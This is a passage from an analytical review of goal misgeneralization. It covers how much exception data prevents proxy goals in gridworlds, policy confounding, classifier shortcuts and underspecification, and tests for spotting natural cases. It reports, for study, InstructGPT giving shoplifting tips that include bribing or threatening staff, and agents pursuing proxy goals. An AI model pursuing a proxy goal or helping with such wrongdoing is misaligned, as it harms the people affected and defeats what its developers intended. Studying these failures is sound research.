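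Like Friedl and colleagues' lemma, the theorem shows only that this can happen. An agent with the intended goal also passes and scores higher. The theorem doesn't establish which agent is more likely, so the probability of failure can't be calculated from the 1% and 2% in the example.

Raising α above ε doesn't guarantee that training prevents the wrong goal either, because the agent may lose less than a full point on an exception. If it loses L points per exception on average, its shortfall in training is αL. With 5% exceptions and a loss of 0.3 points on each, the shortfall is 0.015, which is still within a tolerance of 0.02.

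This could explain why the corner goal persisted in Maze. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, which means that each step of delay multiplies the value of the cheese by 0.999. Suppose an agent goes to the corner first and then doubles back to cheese five squares away. It wastes about ten steps, which reduces the reward by 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. Even if nearly every training maze were an exception, an agent with this habit would lose only about 1% of the reward, though it would lose all of it in a test maze where it never found its way back to the cheese.

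ε stands for whatever keeps training short of the optimum, such as limited time, and developers don't choose it directly. If ε were zero, one exception could be enough to prevent the wrong goal. In an invented example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant that books flights searches for any set of preferences that exactly fits all of Alice's past choices. Her two past choices allow it to conclude that she likes expensive night flights. A third choice, in which she took a cheap daytime flight over an expensive night flight, would rule that out.

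### Thresholds in three gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many exceptions standard training, which draws new levels from a fixed mix throughout, needs to prevent the wrong goal. They tested shares from 0.001% to 10% in their three gridworlds. The numbers in the last column are estimates based on the length of the training runs, which drew about 1.6 million levels in each cheese maze and 3.1 million in Keys and Chests.

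| Gridworld | Share of exceptions at which standard training stopped failing | Approximate number of exceptions in a run at that share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | 156,000 |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | 312,000 |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | 16,000 |

In Cheese in the Corner, an agent could train on roughly 16,000 mazes with randomly placed cheese and still learn to go to the corner, because those mazes were only 1% of the total.

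The researchers also scored the agents on the proxy goal, which was never used in training, to check that low scores were not just due to incompetence. Agents that missed the cheese usually reached the corner or the dish. For Keys and Chests, where a proxy score is harder to define, the researchers counted the keys an agent carried. The test levels had only three chests, so carrying more than three keys was pointless.

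Abdel Sadek and colleagues contrast their results with CoinRun, where they say that making 2% of training exceptions prevented goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues claimed only that 2% greatly reduced the problem. Even so, the gap between 2% and 10% is real, and it could have many causes, since the games and the training differed in several ways.

The threshold for Cheese on a Dish also depends on how the researchers represented the dish. An agent in this maze sees several grids of numbers, one of which marks the cheese. To bring out the failure, the researchers marked the dish in six identical grids, which made it the easier cue to learn. When they marked it in only one, standard training was fairly robust even with very few exceptions. The number of exceptions needed therefore depends partly on how conspicuous the misleading cue is, so a figure from one system can't simply be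 applied to another.

Longer training helped a little. With 0.1% exceptions in Cheese on a Dish, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, because longer training should reduce the tolerated shortfall. The benefit faded at lower shares, even after 1.5 billion steps, when an agent had met 7.5 times as many exceptions as in the usual run. Collecting more data of the same kind may therefore help only a little, since it adds exceptions without raising their share.

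### Training that looks for exceptions

Standard training includes exceptions only as often as they occur, but other methods search for them. Several of these methods use regret, the best possible return on a level minus the return the agent gets. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. In regret-based training, a second program called the adversary selects levels on which the agent seems to have high regret, and the agent trains on those.

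The ideal version minimizes the agent's regret on the worst mix of levels the adversary could choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best possible return on any mix of levels, however rare the exceptions were at first. This is because a perfect policy has zero regret on every level, so the minimum is zero and a policy within ε of it has at most ε regret on any mix. The guarantee covers only levels available to the adversary, and it weakens if the agent can't see everything relevant about a level.

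Real adversaries are less thorough. The researchers tested a simple one that stores 4,096 levels from the ordinary training mix and replays those with the highest estimated regret. They also tested one that edits stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, which can turn one exception into many. To estimate regret, both adversaries need a value for the best possible return on a level. This can be the best return the agent has ever achieved on that level, or an exact value calculated by a separate program, which would be impractical for most real tasks.

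When exceptions made up 1% of training in Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal, but standard training failed. The editing adversary with exact values did well in all three gridworlds at every nonzero share of exceptions tested. At the lowest share, a whole run in a cheese maze would include only about 16 exceptions.

The same adversary did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests when it didn't have exact values. The exceptional levels there have few chests, so the agent seldom achieved a high return by luck, and the adversary's estimate of how much better the agent could have done was too low.

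Picking the levels where the agent scores lowest, instead of those with the highest regret, did not work. For most training mixes, an adversary that did this filled about 80% of its store with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. No agent can score on these mazes, so the agent learns nothing from training on them.

When the training mix contained no exceptions, the adversary could prevent the failure only when its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. The designers therefore had to make the cheese's position editable. That is easier than knowing in advance that the position will mislead the agent, but it still limits the search to features the designers thought to include.

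### Whether an easy cure makes natural cases rare

A sceptic could argue from the CoinRun results that goal misgeneralization must be rare outside the laboratory. In CoinRun, a few exceptions in training largely prevented the failure. Large datasets contain a few exceptions to almost any pattern, so most systems trained on them should learn the intended goal.

The argument is fairly strong for cues that vary by themselves, such as the places where Alice likes to meet, because exceptions turn up whether or not a developer looks for them. But "a few" exceptions meant 2% in CoinRun and about 10% in two of the gridworlds. A pattern with 3% exceptions would be mostly harmless judging by CoinRun, but would still cause the failure judging by Cheese in the Corner. In Maze, even very frequent exceptions were not enough to prevent the wrong goal when they all lay near the corner.

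The argument fails for fixed features, because they have no exceptions in training. None of Alice's bookings before 2020 took place in a pandemic, so training the assistant on more of them would not have added an exception. Someone has to think of the feature and add exceptions to the training data. In the experiments with coins, cheese and keys, the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

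Shah and colleagues say a core difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity before a system is in use. They note that developers often fail to do this even for image classifiers, which have a much simpler task than an assistant. General variety is not enough, since the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its training levels varied. For Cultural Transmission, the developers suggested training with a wider range of partners, but that fix is easy to identify only once someone has imagined a partner that misleads.

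Suppose a developer tries to vary everything by listing 300 features and changing each one independently in 2% of training levels. The average level then has six changes, and only 0.98^300, or about 0.2%, of the levels have none. This might be feasible in a simulator, but it would be much harder with data from real people. It would also cover only the listed features, and 2% would probably be too little for some of them.

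If no exceptions are available before a system is in use, training cannot amplify them, and other remedies are needed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention research on agents that recognize an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, though asking has some downside. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and deferring to a person when their outputs differ, but warn that requiring unanimity may make the system too cautious. Both remedies are more demanding than moving a coin in 2% of levels.

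Exceptions also need the right reward, which is easy to provide in a game but not when people supply the judgments. InstructGPT may be an example. Shah and colleagues speculate that its fine-tuning included few harmful questions, the exceptions to the rule that informative answers are good. One of the model's developers guessed that the rewards for informative answers to those questions were quite noisy, because some raters preferred the harmful answer and others did not.

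A simple calculation shows how much noise can matter. Suppose the raters favour the intended behaviour in a proportion q of the exceptions and the proxy behaviour in the rest. The average advantage of the intended behaviour is then

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

If q is 75%, the advantage is half what it would be with perfect ratings, so a 2% share of exceptions favours the intended goal only as much as a perfectly rated 1% share would. If q is 50%, the exceptions favour neither goal. Below 50%, they reward the proxy goal, and the resulting failure is specification gaming instead of goal misgeneralization. This is why Shah and colleagues leave open which of the two InstructGPT's failure is.

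Regret-based training could make such errors worse. The adversary looks for situations in which the agent's measured return is far below the best possible return. If the reward is wrong in some rare situation, an agent that behaves as intended there will seem to have high regret, so the adversary will repeatedly make it train on the error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare situations.

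## How misleading correlations arise when nobody plants them

In six of the nine main cases from 2022, researchers planted the correlation between the goal and the cue. Misleading correlations also arise easily without planting, as a by-product of how people collect data and how agents behave while they learn. If they rarely did, goal misgeneralization would occur mainly in experiments designed to produce it. It is much less clear how often these unplanted correlations lead a system to pursue a different goal.

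### Rulers, ink and hospitals

Photographs of skin lesions sometimes include a ruler. In *Automated classification of skin lesions* (2018), Narla and colleagues noted that their classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues found a similar problem with the ink markings that surgeons draw on skin. Shah and colleagues, who interpret the ruler case as goal misgeneralization, describe the cue in Winkler's study as "patches", although its title refers to surgical skin markings.

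A correlation like this needs only a habit among the people who take the pictures. As an invented example, suppose 20% of photographed lesions are malignant, and doctors put a ruler beside 60% of the malignant ones but only 20% of the benign ones, perhaps because they measure whatever worries them. The share of malignant lesions among pictures with a ruler is then

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%.

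On these pictures, a classifier that gives weight to rulers uses the evidence well. But in a clinic where staff photograph every lesion with a ruler, the ruler carries no information about cancer, and the classifier still triples its estimate of the odds of cancer for every patient.

In CoinRun, running to the end of the level earned the agent the same reward as going for the coin, but a classifier that uses the ruler scores higher in training than one that uses only the lesion. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) classify reliance on ink markings as a structural failure, which they distinguish from underspecification. Retraining with another seed is unlikely to fix a structural failure, because the training data favour the cue.

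The ruler case is therefore hard to classify. Every label was correct, as goal misgeneralization requires, but the overall training score rewarded attention to the ruler, which is closer to specification gaming.

Hospitals can leave similar traces in X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test whether models trained on some of them also worked at outside hospitals. According to Shah and colleagues, the system was more likely to predict pneumonia for X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients.

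A model can look accurate this way without learning anything about lungs. For example, two hospitals might each supply 1,000 X-rays, with pneumonia in 200 from the first and 20 from the second. A program that recognises only the hospital gives every X-ray from the first a higher score. Given one random X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the program ranks the pair correctly about 50% of the time, ranks it wrongly 4% of the time, and ties them the other 46%. If a coin toss settles the ties, it is right about 73% of the time. At a third hospital, all the scores are equal, so its success rate falls to 50%, the same as chance.

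In this example, the correlation exists only because someone pooled data from two hospitals. In data from just one of them, the hospital never varies, so it can't help predict anything. Developers often pool data to make it more diverse, but here the diversity created the misleading cue.

Shah and colleagues also include a controversial 2016 attempt to predict criminality from photographs of faces, research they say they do not endorse. Critics suggested that the people in the non-criminal set were smiling and those in the criminal set were frowning. This is the weakest of the classifier cases because it is based on a possible bias in the photographs. One could test this directly by showing the classifier the same faces with different expressions.

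### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, though people often cite it as an example of an accident. All the wolf pictures they chose for training contained snow, and the classifier then called an animal a wolf if there was snow and a husky otherwise, regardless of other features. Their paper was about explaining the predictions of classifiers, and a classifier with a known fault is useful for testing explanations.

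The correlation between wolves and snow was planted, as was the one Langosco and colleagues created by fixing the cheese in the corner of their maze, so neither case shows how often such correlations arise by themselves. The wolf story is easy to misremember as an accident because an accident would have been plausible. Photographers probably do find more wolves than huskies in snow, and a careless collection of pictures could have produced the same classifier, but that is a guess.

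### An agent's habits

Classifiers learn from data that other people collected, but a reinforcement-learning agent produces much of its own data by acting. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, describe how this can create misleading correlations, which they call policy confounding. (A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions.)

They illustrate this with an imaginary office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. The shortest way to the coffee machine is along a corridor, so the robot goes into the printer room only when someone wants copies. One day the corridor is blocked. The robot sets out for coffee through the printer room and comes back with copies. The printer room had become a sign that copies were wanted because the robot always took the shorter route, not because anyone arranged it.

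Their main experiment, Frozen T-Maze, works the same way. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but it can remember it. It then moves right, towards a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. It gains 1 point for reaching the goal that matches the signal, loses 1 point for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 points for each step.

At first the agent wanders, so its position is only weakly related to the signal it saw, and it has to remember the colour to choose the right goal. Once it learns the shortest routes, it goes up immediately after a green signal and down after a purple one, so it is on the upper path only when the signal was green. It can then forget the colour and follow its path without losing any reward.

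The formal definition compares what the agent's position predicts under its usual habits with what it would predict if someone placed the agent there. For the green goal, the two rewards are

R(at the green goal) = +1, but R(do(at the green goal)) = +1 or −1.

The "do" stands for an intervention, such as placing the agent at the goal. After the intervention, the agent's position no longer indicates the signal on which the reward depends. The policy has confounded the agent's representation of its situation whenever two such predictions differ.

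Suau and colleagues broke the correlation by putting ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. They trained agents with PPO, a common method that learns only from the agent's recent attempts. Across ten seeds, the agents did much worse on average with the ice, because they could no longer choose the correct goal.

The agents had earlier learned to use the signal. Suau and colleagues measured this by swapping the colour in an agent's record of what it had seen and checking whether its choices changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap made a large difference near the end of the upper path, but by 100,000 steps it made none there. In all three mazes they built, performance in the altered version first rose during training and then fell as the agents settled into a routine.

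The opposite happened in Cheese on a Dish, where longer training helped a little. There, a program supplied exceptions at a constant rate however well the agent played. In Frozen T-Maze, the exceptions came from the agent's own mistakes, so they disappeared as it improved.

### How fast the exceptions disappear

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) measures this effect in Key2Door, a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent can move left or right, and it earns a point for reaching the door only if it has the key. It can see its location and whether it has the key. (In the 2023 version, it had to remember whether it had collected the key.) In training it always starts near the key, so it usually has the key when it reaches the square next to the door.

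| Chance that the agent picks the best move | Share of time beside the door with the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random movement) | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| 60% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 99.9% | Less than 0.1% |

The agent could learn to check for the key from the times it is beside the door without it. These exceptions make up about a sixth of its time beside the door while it moves at random, but almost none once it plays well. In two of the gridworlds described earlier, standard training failed until exceptions reached about 10%. That threshold may not apply to this corridor, but if the agent keeps improving, the share of exceptions could fall below almost any threshold.

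Some ordinary training choices can prevent the problem. DQN, a method that also learns from stored past experience, performed optimally in all three altered mazes when it had enough storage. In Frozen T-Maze, 100,000 stored experiences were enough, but when DQN kept only the latest 10,000, it lost the early wandering and its performance declined. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in Frozen T-Maze, but random actions were not enough in Key2Door.

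Suau examines a less obvious choice, which is whether the agent learns from the value of each action or from its advantage. The value is the reward the agent can expect after the action, and the advantage is that value minus the average for the situation. If an agent knows only its location, "beside the door with the key" and "beside the door without it" count as the same situation. In that case

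advantage = (1 − p) × (value of this combination − average value of the others),

where a combination is one full state and one action, such as having the key and moving right, and p is how often that combination occurs when the agent is at that location. The factor 1 − p shrinks the advantage of common combinations.

For the agent that picks the best move 90% of the time, moving right with the key has a value of 1 but an advantage of only 0.006. Moving right without the key has a value of 0 and an advantage of −0.994. If the agent learns from raw values, the common combination therefore has a strong effect on training and the rare mistake has none. If it learns from advantages, the common combination has little effect and the rare mistake has a strong one. Both methods would give the same result if training could average over all possible experience, but each update uses a limited batch,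 which may contain no exceptions.

In all three mazes, agents trained on advantages performed well in both the original and altered versions, while agents trained on raw values did badly in the altered ones. PPO normally uses advantages, so the failures from 2023 are puzzling. Suau suspects they happened because most PPO programs rescale the advantages within each batch, which cancels their benefit. When he rescaled them in Key2Door, the agents again failed the test. A developer could therefore cause or prevent this failure through a default software setting, without thinking about goals.

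### How natural these habits are

Suau and colleagues contrast their results with those of Langosco and colleagues, who put the misleading features into their environments. The contrast is partly fair, because nobody made a position in the maze predict the signal. But Suau and colleagues still designed all three mazes to show the effect, and they added the ice. They say the extent of policy confounding in realistic settings is beyond the scope of their paper, and Suau likewise draws no conclusion about more complex environments.

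Suau and colleagues review studies that give better evidence that the mechanism is widespread, most of which used existing benchmarks. In a collection of Atari games, each game started and unfolded the same way every time, so a program could score highly by memorising a sequence of moves. Other agents used the game timer or background clouds to decide what to do next, because both changed as the agent progressed. In MuJoCo, which simulates moving bodies, well-trained agents did badly when they started in situations that their own policy would not have led to.

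These studies suggest that agents often pick up accidental regularities, but most of the failures look like lost competence. A simulated body that performs badly from an unfamiliar posture has not obviously adopted a new goal. In the third maze, Diversion, a sign forces the agent off its usual row, and a fall in reward could also just mean that the agent had lost its way. Frozen T-Maze and Key2Door are closer to goal misgeneralization because the agent still heads to a place that used to be right.

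### Same score, different behaviour

All the examples so far depend on someone identifying the cue, but D'Amour and colleagues used a method that doesn't. They trained the same model many times with different seeds, confirmed that the copies scored about equally on the standard test, and then compared them on stress tests, which change the data in ways that might matter in practice.

In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

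| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 percentage points |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 2.4 percentage points |

The copies performed almost identically on the ordinary test, but their performance varied 24 times as much on the pixelated pictures. A developer who used only the ordinary test would have had no reason to prefer one copy to another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents were also sensitive to seeds, but ResNet-50 is much closer to the models that companies use.

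The spread between copies is still small compared with the overall drop in accuracy. Average accuracy fell by 56 points on the pixelated pictures, and the best of 50 copies would probably be only about five points above the average. Differences between seeds therefore can't explain most of the drop, which every copy shared. A wrong answer about a pixelated photograph also doesn't suggest that the model is pursuing a different goal.

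A second experiment, more relevant to misleading cues, used models built on the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. Their scores on the standard test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, while the correlation between their outputs and gender statistics ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. The models thus seem to have relied on gender associations to very different degrees, which hardly affected their scores on the standard test.

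D'Amour et al. (2022), the journal version of the study, gives examples of underspecification from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, medical genomics, and the prediction of clinical risk from health records. Underspecification doesn't create correlations, but it means that ordinary training often doesn't determine which ones a model will use. These examples can't be used to estimate what share of all models has the problem, because the researchers chose which models and stress tests to include.

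### The argument from common proxies

Langosco and colleagues argue that the conditions for goal misgeneralization are "quite weak" because almost every real problem needs diverse training and complex environments are full of proxies. They also expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because a proxy may depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. In Keys and Chests, for instance, an agent encounters keys before it can get any reward from chests.

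They support this with an analogy to evolution, which selects for having descendants, although people care more about food and love, which used to go along with it. They also cite 2010 research showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it. If so, proxies can be useful to a learner as well as easy to learn.

The evidence in this section supports the claim that proxies are common. Rulers, hospitals, timers and an agent's own routes are very different things, but each became a reliable sign of something else without anyone planning it. The analogy with evolution is weaker evidence because it is a single case of a very different process.

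A proxy causes a failure only if it later diverges from the intended goal, and many proxies never do. The office robot will fetch coffee correctly for years if the corridor stays open. A lesion classifier will continue to benefit from doctors' habit with rulers if it stays in a clinic where they keep that habit. Estimating how often proxies cause failures from how often they exist will therefore give too high a figure.

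The two conditions also work against each other, because diverse training gives a system robust skills but tends to break correlations, as the random actions did in Frozen T-Maze. Both conditions can still hold at once, as they did in CoinRun. Each is weak by itself, but finding out how often they hold together for the same feature would require measuring the fixed-feature share, which nobody has done.

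Where both conditions hold, Langosco and colleagues expect the outcome to depend mostly on inductive biases. The argument from common proxies is therefore a reason to expect opportunities for goal misgeneralization, but it doesn't show how many of them result in misgeneralization.

### From a correlation to a goal

A misleading correlation leads to goal misgeneralization only if the system learns to use the cue and then follows it competently when it is misleading. The examples vary a good deal in how competently the system follows the misleading cue.

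| Example | Source of the correlation | Behaviour | Does it resemble another goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | How people photographed lesions | More likely to call a lesion malignant if there is a ruler | Partly |
| Hospitals | Differences between hospitals' patients | More likely to predict pneumonia at hospitals with sicker patients | Partly |
| Wolves and huskies | Planted by the researchers | Calls an animal a wolf whenever there is snow | Yes |
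| Frozen T-Maze | The agent's own routes | Can't choose the right goal after slipping on the ice | Probably |
| Key2Door | The agent's own routes | Heads for the door without the key | Probably |
| Pixelated photographs | No particular cue identified | Makes many more mistakes | No |
| MuJoCo | The agent's own habits | Performs badly from unfamiliar situations | Probably not |

Of the three classifiers in the table, only the wolf classifier reportedly followed its cue generally, and the researchers had planted that correlation. The skin and pneumonia classifiers were "more likely" to give a certain answer, which could describe a model that detects disease fairly well but is influenced by an irrelevant cue in close cases. To meet the standard that Shah and colleagues set for their own main examples, a skin classifier would have to sort pictures almost perfectly by whether a ruler is present,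 which is a much stronger claim than the one they report.

People also disagree about whether a classifier can have a goal. Shah and colleagues count classifier cases as goal misgeneralization because their definition depends only on behaviour, and a classifier's answers can look like good performance on another task, such as detecting snow.

Langosco and colleagues find it hard to distinguish a wrong goal from a lost capability in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, they say, capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to understanding what earns reward. The CoinRun agent shows its capability by jumping over obstacles and its goal by where it goes, so an observer can see that the agent is still capable when its goal is wrong. A classifier produces only a label. If it calls a harmless lesion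 malignant because of a ruler in the image, the same answer can be described as competent ruler detection or as a failure to tell harmless lesions from malignant ones.

They give the example of adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers disagree about whether such errors are bugs or show that the classifier is using real patterns in the data that people don't notice. If the patterns are real, the classifier may be doing well at a task nobody meant to set.

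Researchers could settle part of the disagreement by applying Shah and colleagues' test of capability. They could briefly retrain a skin classifier on pictures in which rulers are equally common beside harmless and malignant lesions. If it soon became accurate, it probably already had most of the ability to recognise tumours and had been using the wrong cue. If it needed almost as many pictures as a new model would, it had never learned to recognise tumours well, and its reliance on rulers would be better described as a failure of capability.

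## What would count as a naturally occurring case in a deployed system

A naturally occurring case would be a product that learned the wrong goal from correct feedback, without anyone trying to cause this, and then pursued that goal competently in ordinary use. None of the eight firm cases from 2022 fits, because none involves a product. Deciding whether an incident fits takes five tests.

| Test | Origin |
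|---|---|
| 1. The developers trained the system for use, not to show the failure | Added |
| 2. The training feedback would have penalised the behaviour | Both definitions from 2022 |
| 3. The system could have done the intended thing in that situation | One of the two definitions |
| 4. One proxy goal predicts the system's behaviour across situations and also fits its behaviour in training | Both definitions, made stricter |
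| 5. The situation arose in use, and no tester arranged it | Added |

Tests 2, 3 and 4 determine whether an incident is goal misgeneralization, and tests 1 and 5 determine whether it occurred naturally. Test 3 comes from Shah and colleagues' definition.

Test 4 is stricter than either published definition. Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour be consistent with some other goal, which an observer can choose after the fact. Test 4 also requires that goal to predict what the system will do in situations nobody has examined yet, which makes it much harder to choose.

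Test 5 depends on why someone created the situation, not on who employs them. A customer who asks a chatbot for help stealing groceries is using it if they want to steal them, but testing it if they want to see whether it will answer.

### InstructGPT and the grocery store

The tests are hard to apply even to InstructGPT, a product whose developers published a lot about its training. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it produced a long paragraph of tips, including bribing or threatening an employee.

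*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. The company started with GPT-3, a model trained on internet text, and had about 40 contractors write good replies for it to copy. The contractors then ranked several replies to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted InstructGPT so that its replies scored well with the reward model.

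InstructGPT clearly passes test 1. Ouyang and colleagues say their work applies to systems that customers use in production. Scale AI (2022), which supplied some of the labellers, reported that InstructGPT models had become the default on OpenAI's service for developers.

It probably passes test 3 as well. Shah and colleagues list its abilities as answering questions and grammar, and don't mention declining to answer. But when a prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, they tended to hold back instead of confidently stating a falsehood. InstructGPT could therefore withhold an answer after a small change to its prompt, which is the kind of evidence their definition calls for. It would also have needed the separate ability to recognise that the question was harmful, which it seems likely to have had.

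Test 5 is unresolved because Shah and colleagues reproduce the exchange without identifying who asked the question. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts for some of their other examples to illustrate particular behaviour. If they chose this one for the same reason, the case fails the test.

### How labellers would have rated a refusal

Test 2 is the hardest to settle. The DeepMind researchers suggest asking whether the labellers would have preferred a polite refusal or the tips InstructGPT gave. If they would have preferred the refusal, the tips are a candidate for goal misgeneralization; otherwise, the failure is specification gaming.

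The written instructions point towards specification gaming. During training, labellers had to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed the order for the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The evaluation guide also lists promoting illegal activity as a harm, so a labeller who followed it would probably have preferred a refusal. One who followed the training instructions could easily have preferred the tips, and only those instructions affected what InstructGPT learned. Ouyang and colleagues write that they let the model give harmful answers when users asked for them, because teaching it to refuse involved difficult design decisions that they left for later.

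Other evidence makes the labellers' reaction less certain. OpenAI had selected them partly for their skill at spotting sensitive content, so some may have marked the tips down despite the instructions. One of the developers guessed that ratings of such answers varied, which fits this possibility. Across all prompts, labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and OpenAI usually had just one labeller judge each comparison.

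With so few opinions, the feedback a model receives can differ from what most labellers think. Suppose 60% of labellers would prefer a response that refuses to give shoplifting tips over one that gives them, and the training data include five such comparisons, each judged by a different labeller. There is a 32% chance that at least three of the five favour the tips, in which case the feedback would reward behaviour that most labellers would have penalised.

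The labellers may also never have seen a refusal. They ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, mostly from versions of the model that had only learned to copy examples. If such a version refused 2% of harmful requests, a refusal would appear in about 8% of sets of four replies and 17% of sets of nine. Comparing replies that all give tips teaches a model which tips people prefer, but not whether to refuse. If the labellers saw no refusals, training would not have distinguished the intended goal from others, which is a condition for goal misgeneralization.

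Shah and colleagues guessed that training included few harmful questions, and OpenAI's records give this some support. Labellers noted whether each reply gave harmful advice, but they flagged it too rarely for OpenAI to compare its models on it.

### Whose feedback counts

OpenAI could answer part of the question without asking anyone, because the reward model can score any reply. If its predictions are accurate, the difference between two scores is

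r(refusal) − r(tips) = log(q / (1 − q)),

where q is the share of labellers who would prefer the refusal. The difference is positive if most of them would.

But the reward model is also a trained system, and it correctly predicted only about 72% of the preferences of the labellers it had learned from. It may have scored the tips above a refusal even if most labellers would have preferred the refusal. In that case, InstructGPT would have given the kind of answer its reward model scored highly, and the reward model would be the part that generalised badly. Under the published definitions, "the feedback" in such a system could mean either the labellers' judgments or the reward model's scores.

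The last stage of training also combined the reward with other aims. Roughly, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to maximise

reward-model score − β × (drift from the version that copied examples) + γ × (fit to internet text),

where β and γ are weights. A refusal could get a higher score from the reward model and still lose overall, because the earlier version seldom refused. An outsider can't check any of this for a particular answer.

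Test 2 also excludes some failures that closely resemble goal misgeneralization. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI system learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. It could learn to predict the engineer's label instead of whether the code works. The two differ only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice, and then the engineer would have approved the system's wrong answer. The behaviour therefore fails test 2, even though every training label was accurate. Such cases probably need their own category, since someone who discovers the bug later could reasonably report the failure under either name.

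### One answer fits many goals

Shah and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT's proxy goal is to be informative, even when that is harmful. The goal of doing what the user asks explains the shoplifting tips equally well and fits some of the model's other behaviour better. When researchers instructed InstructGPT to write toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. But when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it mostly explained why nobody could know, which neither goal explains.

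Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model accepts false premises, as in the answer about socks, because few training prompts contained any, which would be a case of underspecification. They suspect that it hedges, as in the answer about pumpkins, because their own instructions told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, which is closer to specification gaming. The shoplifting answer also begins with a hedge, that no method of stealing is guaranteed to work, so a single reply may show the effects of both causes.

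One episode doesn't narrow down a system's possible goals much. Suppose an observer can think of 1,000 proxy goals, and each wrong one has an even chance of matching the system's behaviour in any episode. About 500 remain after one episode, and it takes around ten episodes to leave only one goal. The goals have to call for different behaviour in those episodes, and ordinary use seldom produces a set of incidents like that. The company can run more trials on its model, but someone with a record of a single conversation may not be able to, especially after the company has replaced the model.

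### Telling a goal from a routine

The formal part of Langosco and colleagues' definition looks like a more rigorous way to apply test 4. It compares goals with fixed routines as explanations of behaviour. They took the method from *Agents and Devices* (2018), where Orseau, McGill and Legg developed it for a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons.

If the triangle is an agent, its goal is one of the balloons, and it takes the best step towards that balloon except when it makes a mistake. If it is a device, it follows a table that gives a move for each combination of its last move and the kind of square in front of it. With 24 combinations and four moves, there are 4^24 possible tables, or more than 10^14. The observer starts out undecided and updates on the path:

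P(agent, given the path) = P(path, if agent) / [P(path, if agent) + P(path, if device)].

As an example, take a path of 20 steps, each of which is the only best move towards the same balloon. Its probability for an agent is 1/4 × 1/21, or 1 in 84. The 1/4 is the chance that the agent wants that balloon, and the 1/21 comes from averaging over every possible rate of mistakes. For a device, if the triangle has always made the same move in the same circumstances, k times so far, the probability that it does so again is

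(k + 1) / (k + 4).

In a straight corridor, where the circumstances never change, multiplying these for all 20 steps gives 1 in 1,771, so the odds are about 21 to 1 that the triangle is an agent.

The method gave sensible results on the paths that Orseau and colleagues tried. It classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device. It did the same for one that turned whenever it met a wall, although an onlooker might have thought this triangle wanted to avoid walls. It classified a triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon as an agent, even though 36 would have been enough.

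Langosco and colleagues applied the method to paths in a 20-by-20 grid. In the table below, "surprise" is minus the logarithm of a path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Surprise if it is an agent | Surprise if it is a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the target in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the target has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
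| Goes to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one path and moves at random until it finds it | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

In the second row, which imitates goal misgeneralization, the gap of 15.9 corresponds to odds of about 8 million to one in favour of an agent. The second and third rows get the same probability, so the calculation doesn't distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. This is why the definition also requires low reward.

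In a large environment, neither half of the calculation works. The agent half requires the best action for every candidate goal, which nobody can compute for a goal like being helpful. The device half relies on circumstances repeating, which almost never happens in long conversations. If every circumstance is new, k is always zero and each step has a probability of 1/4, so the 20-step path has a device probability of about 1 in a trillion. Almost any behaviour that fits some goal would then count as an agent's.

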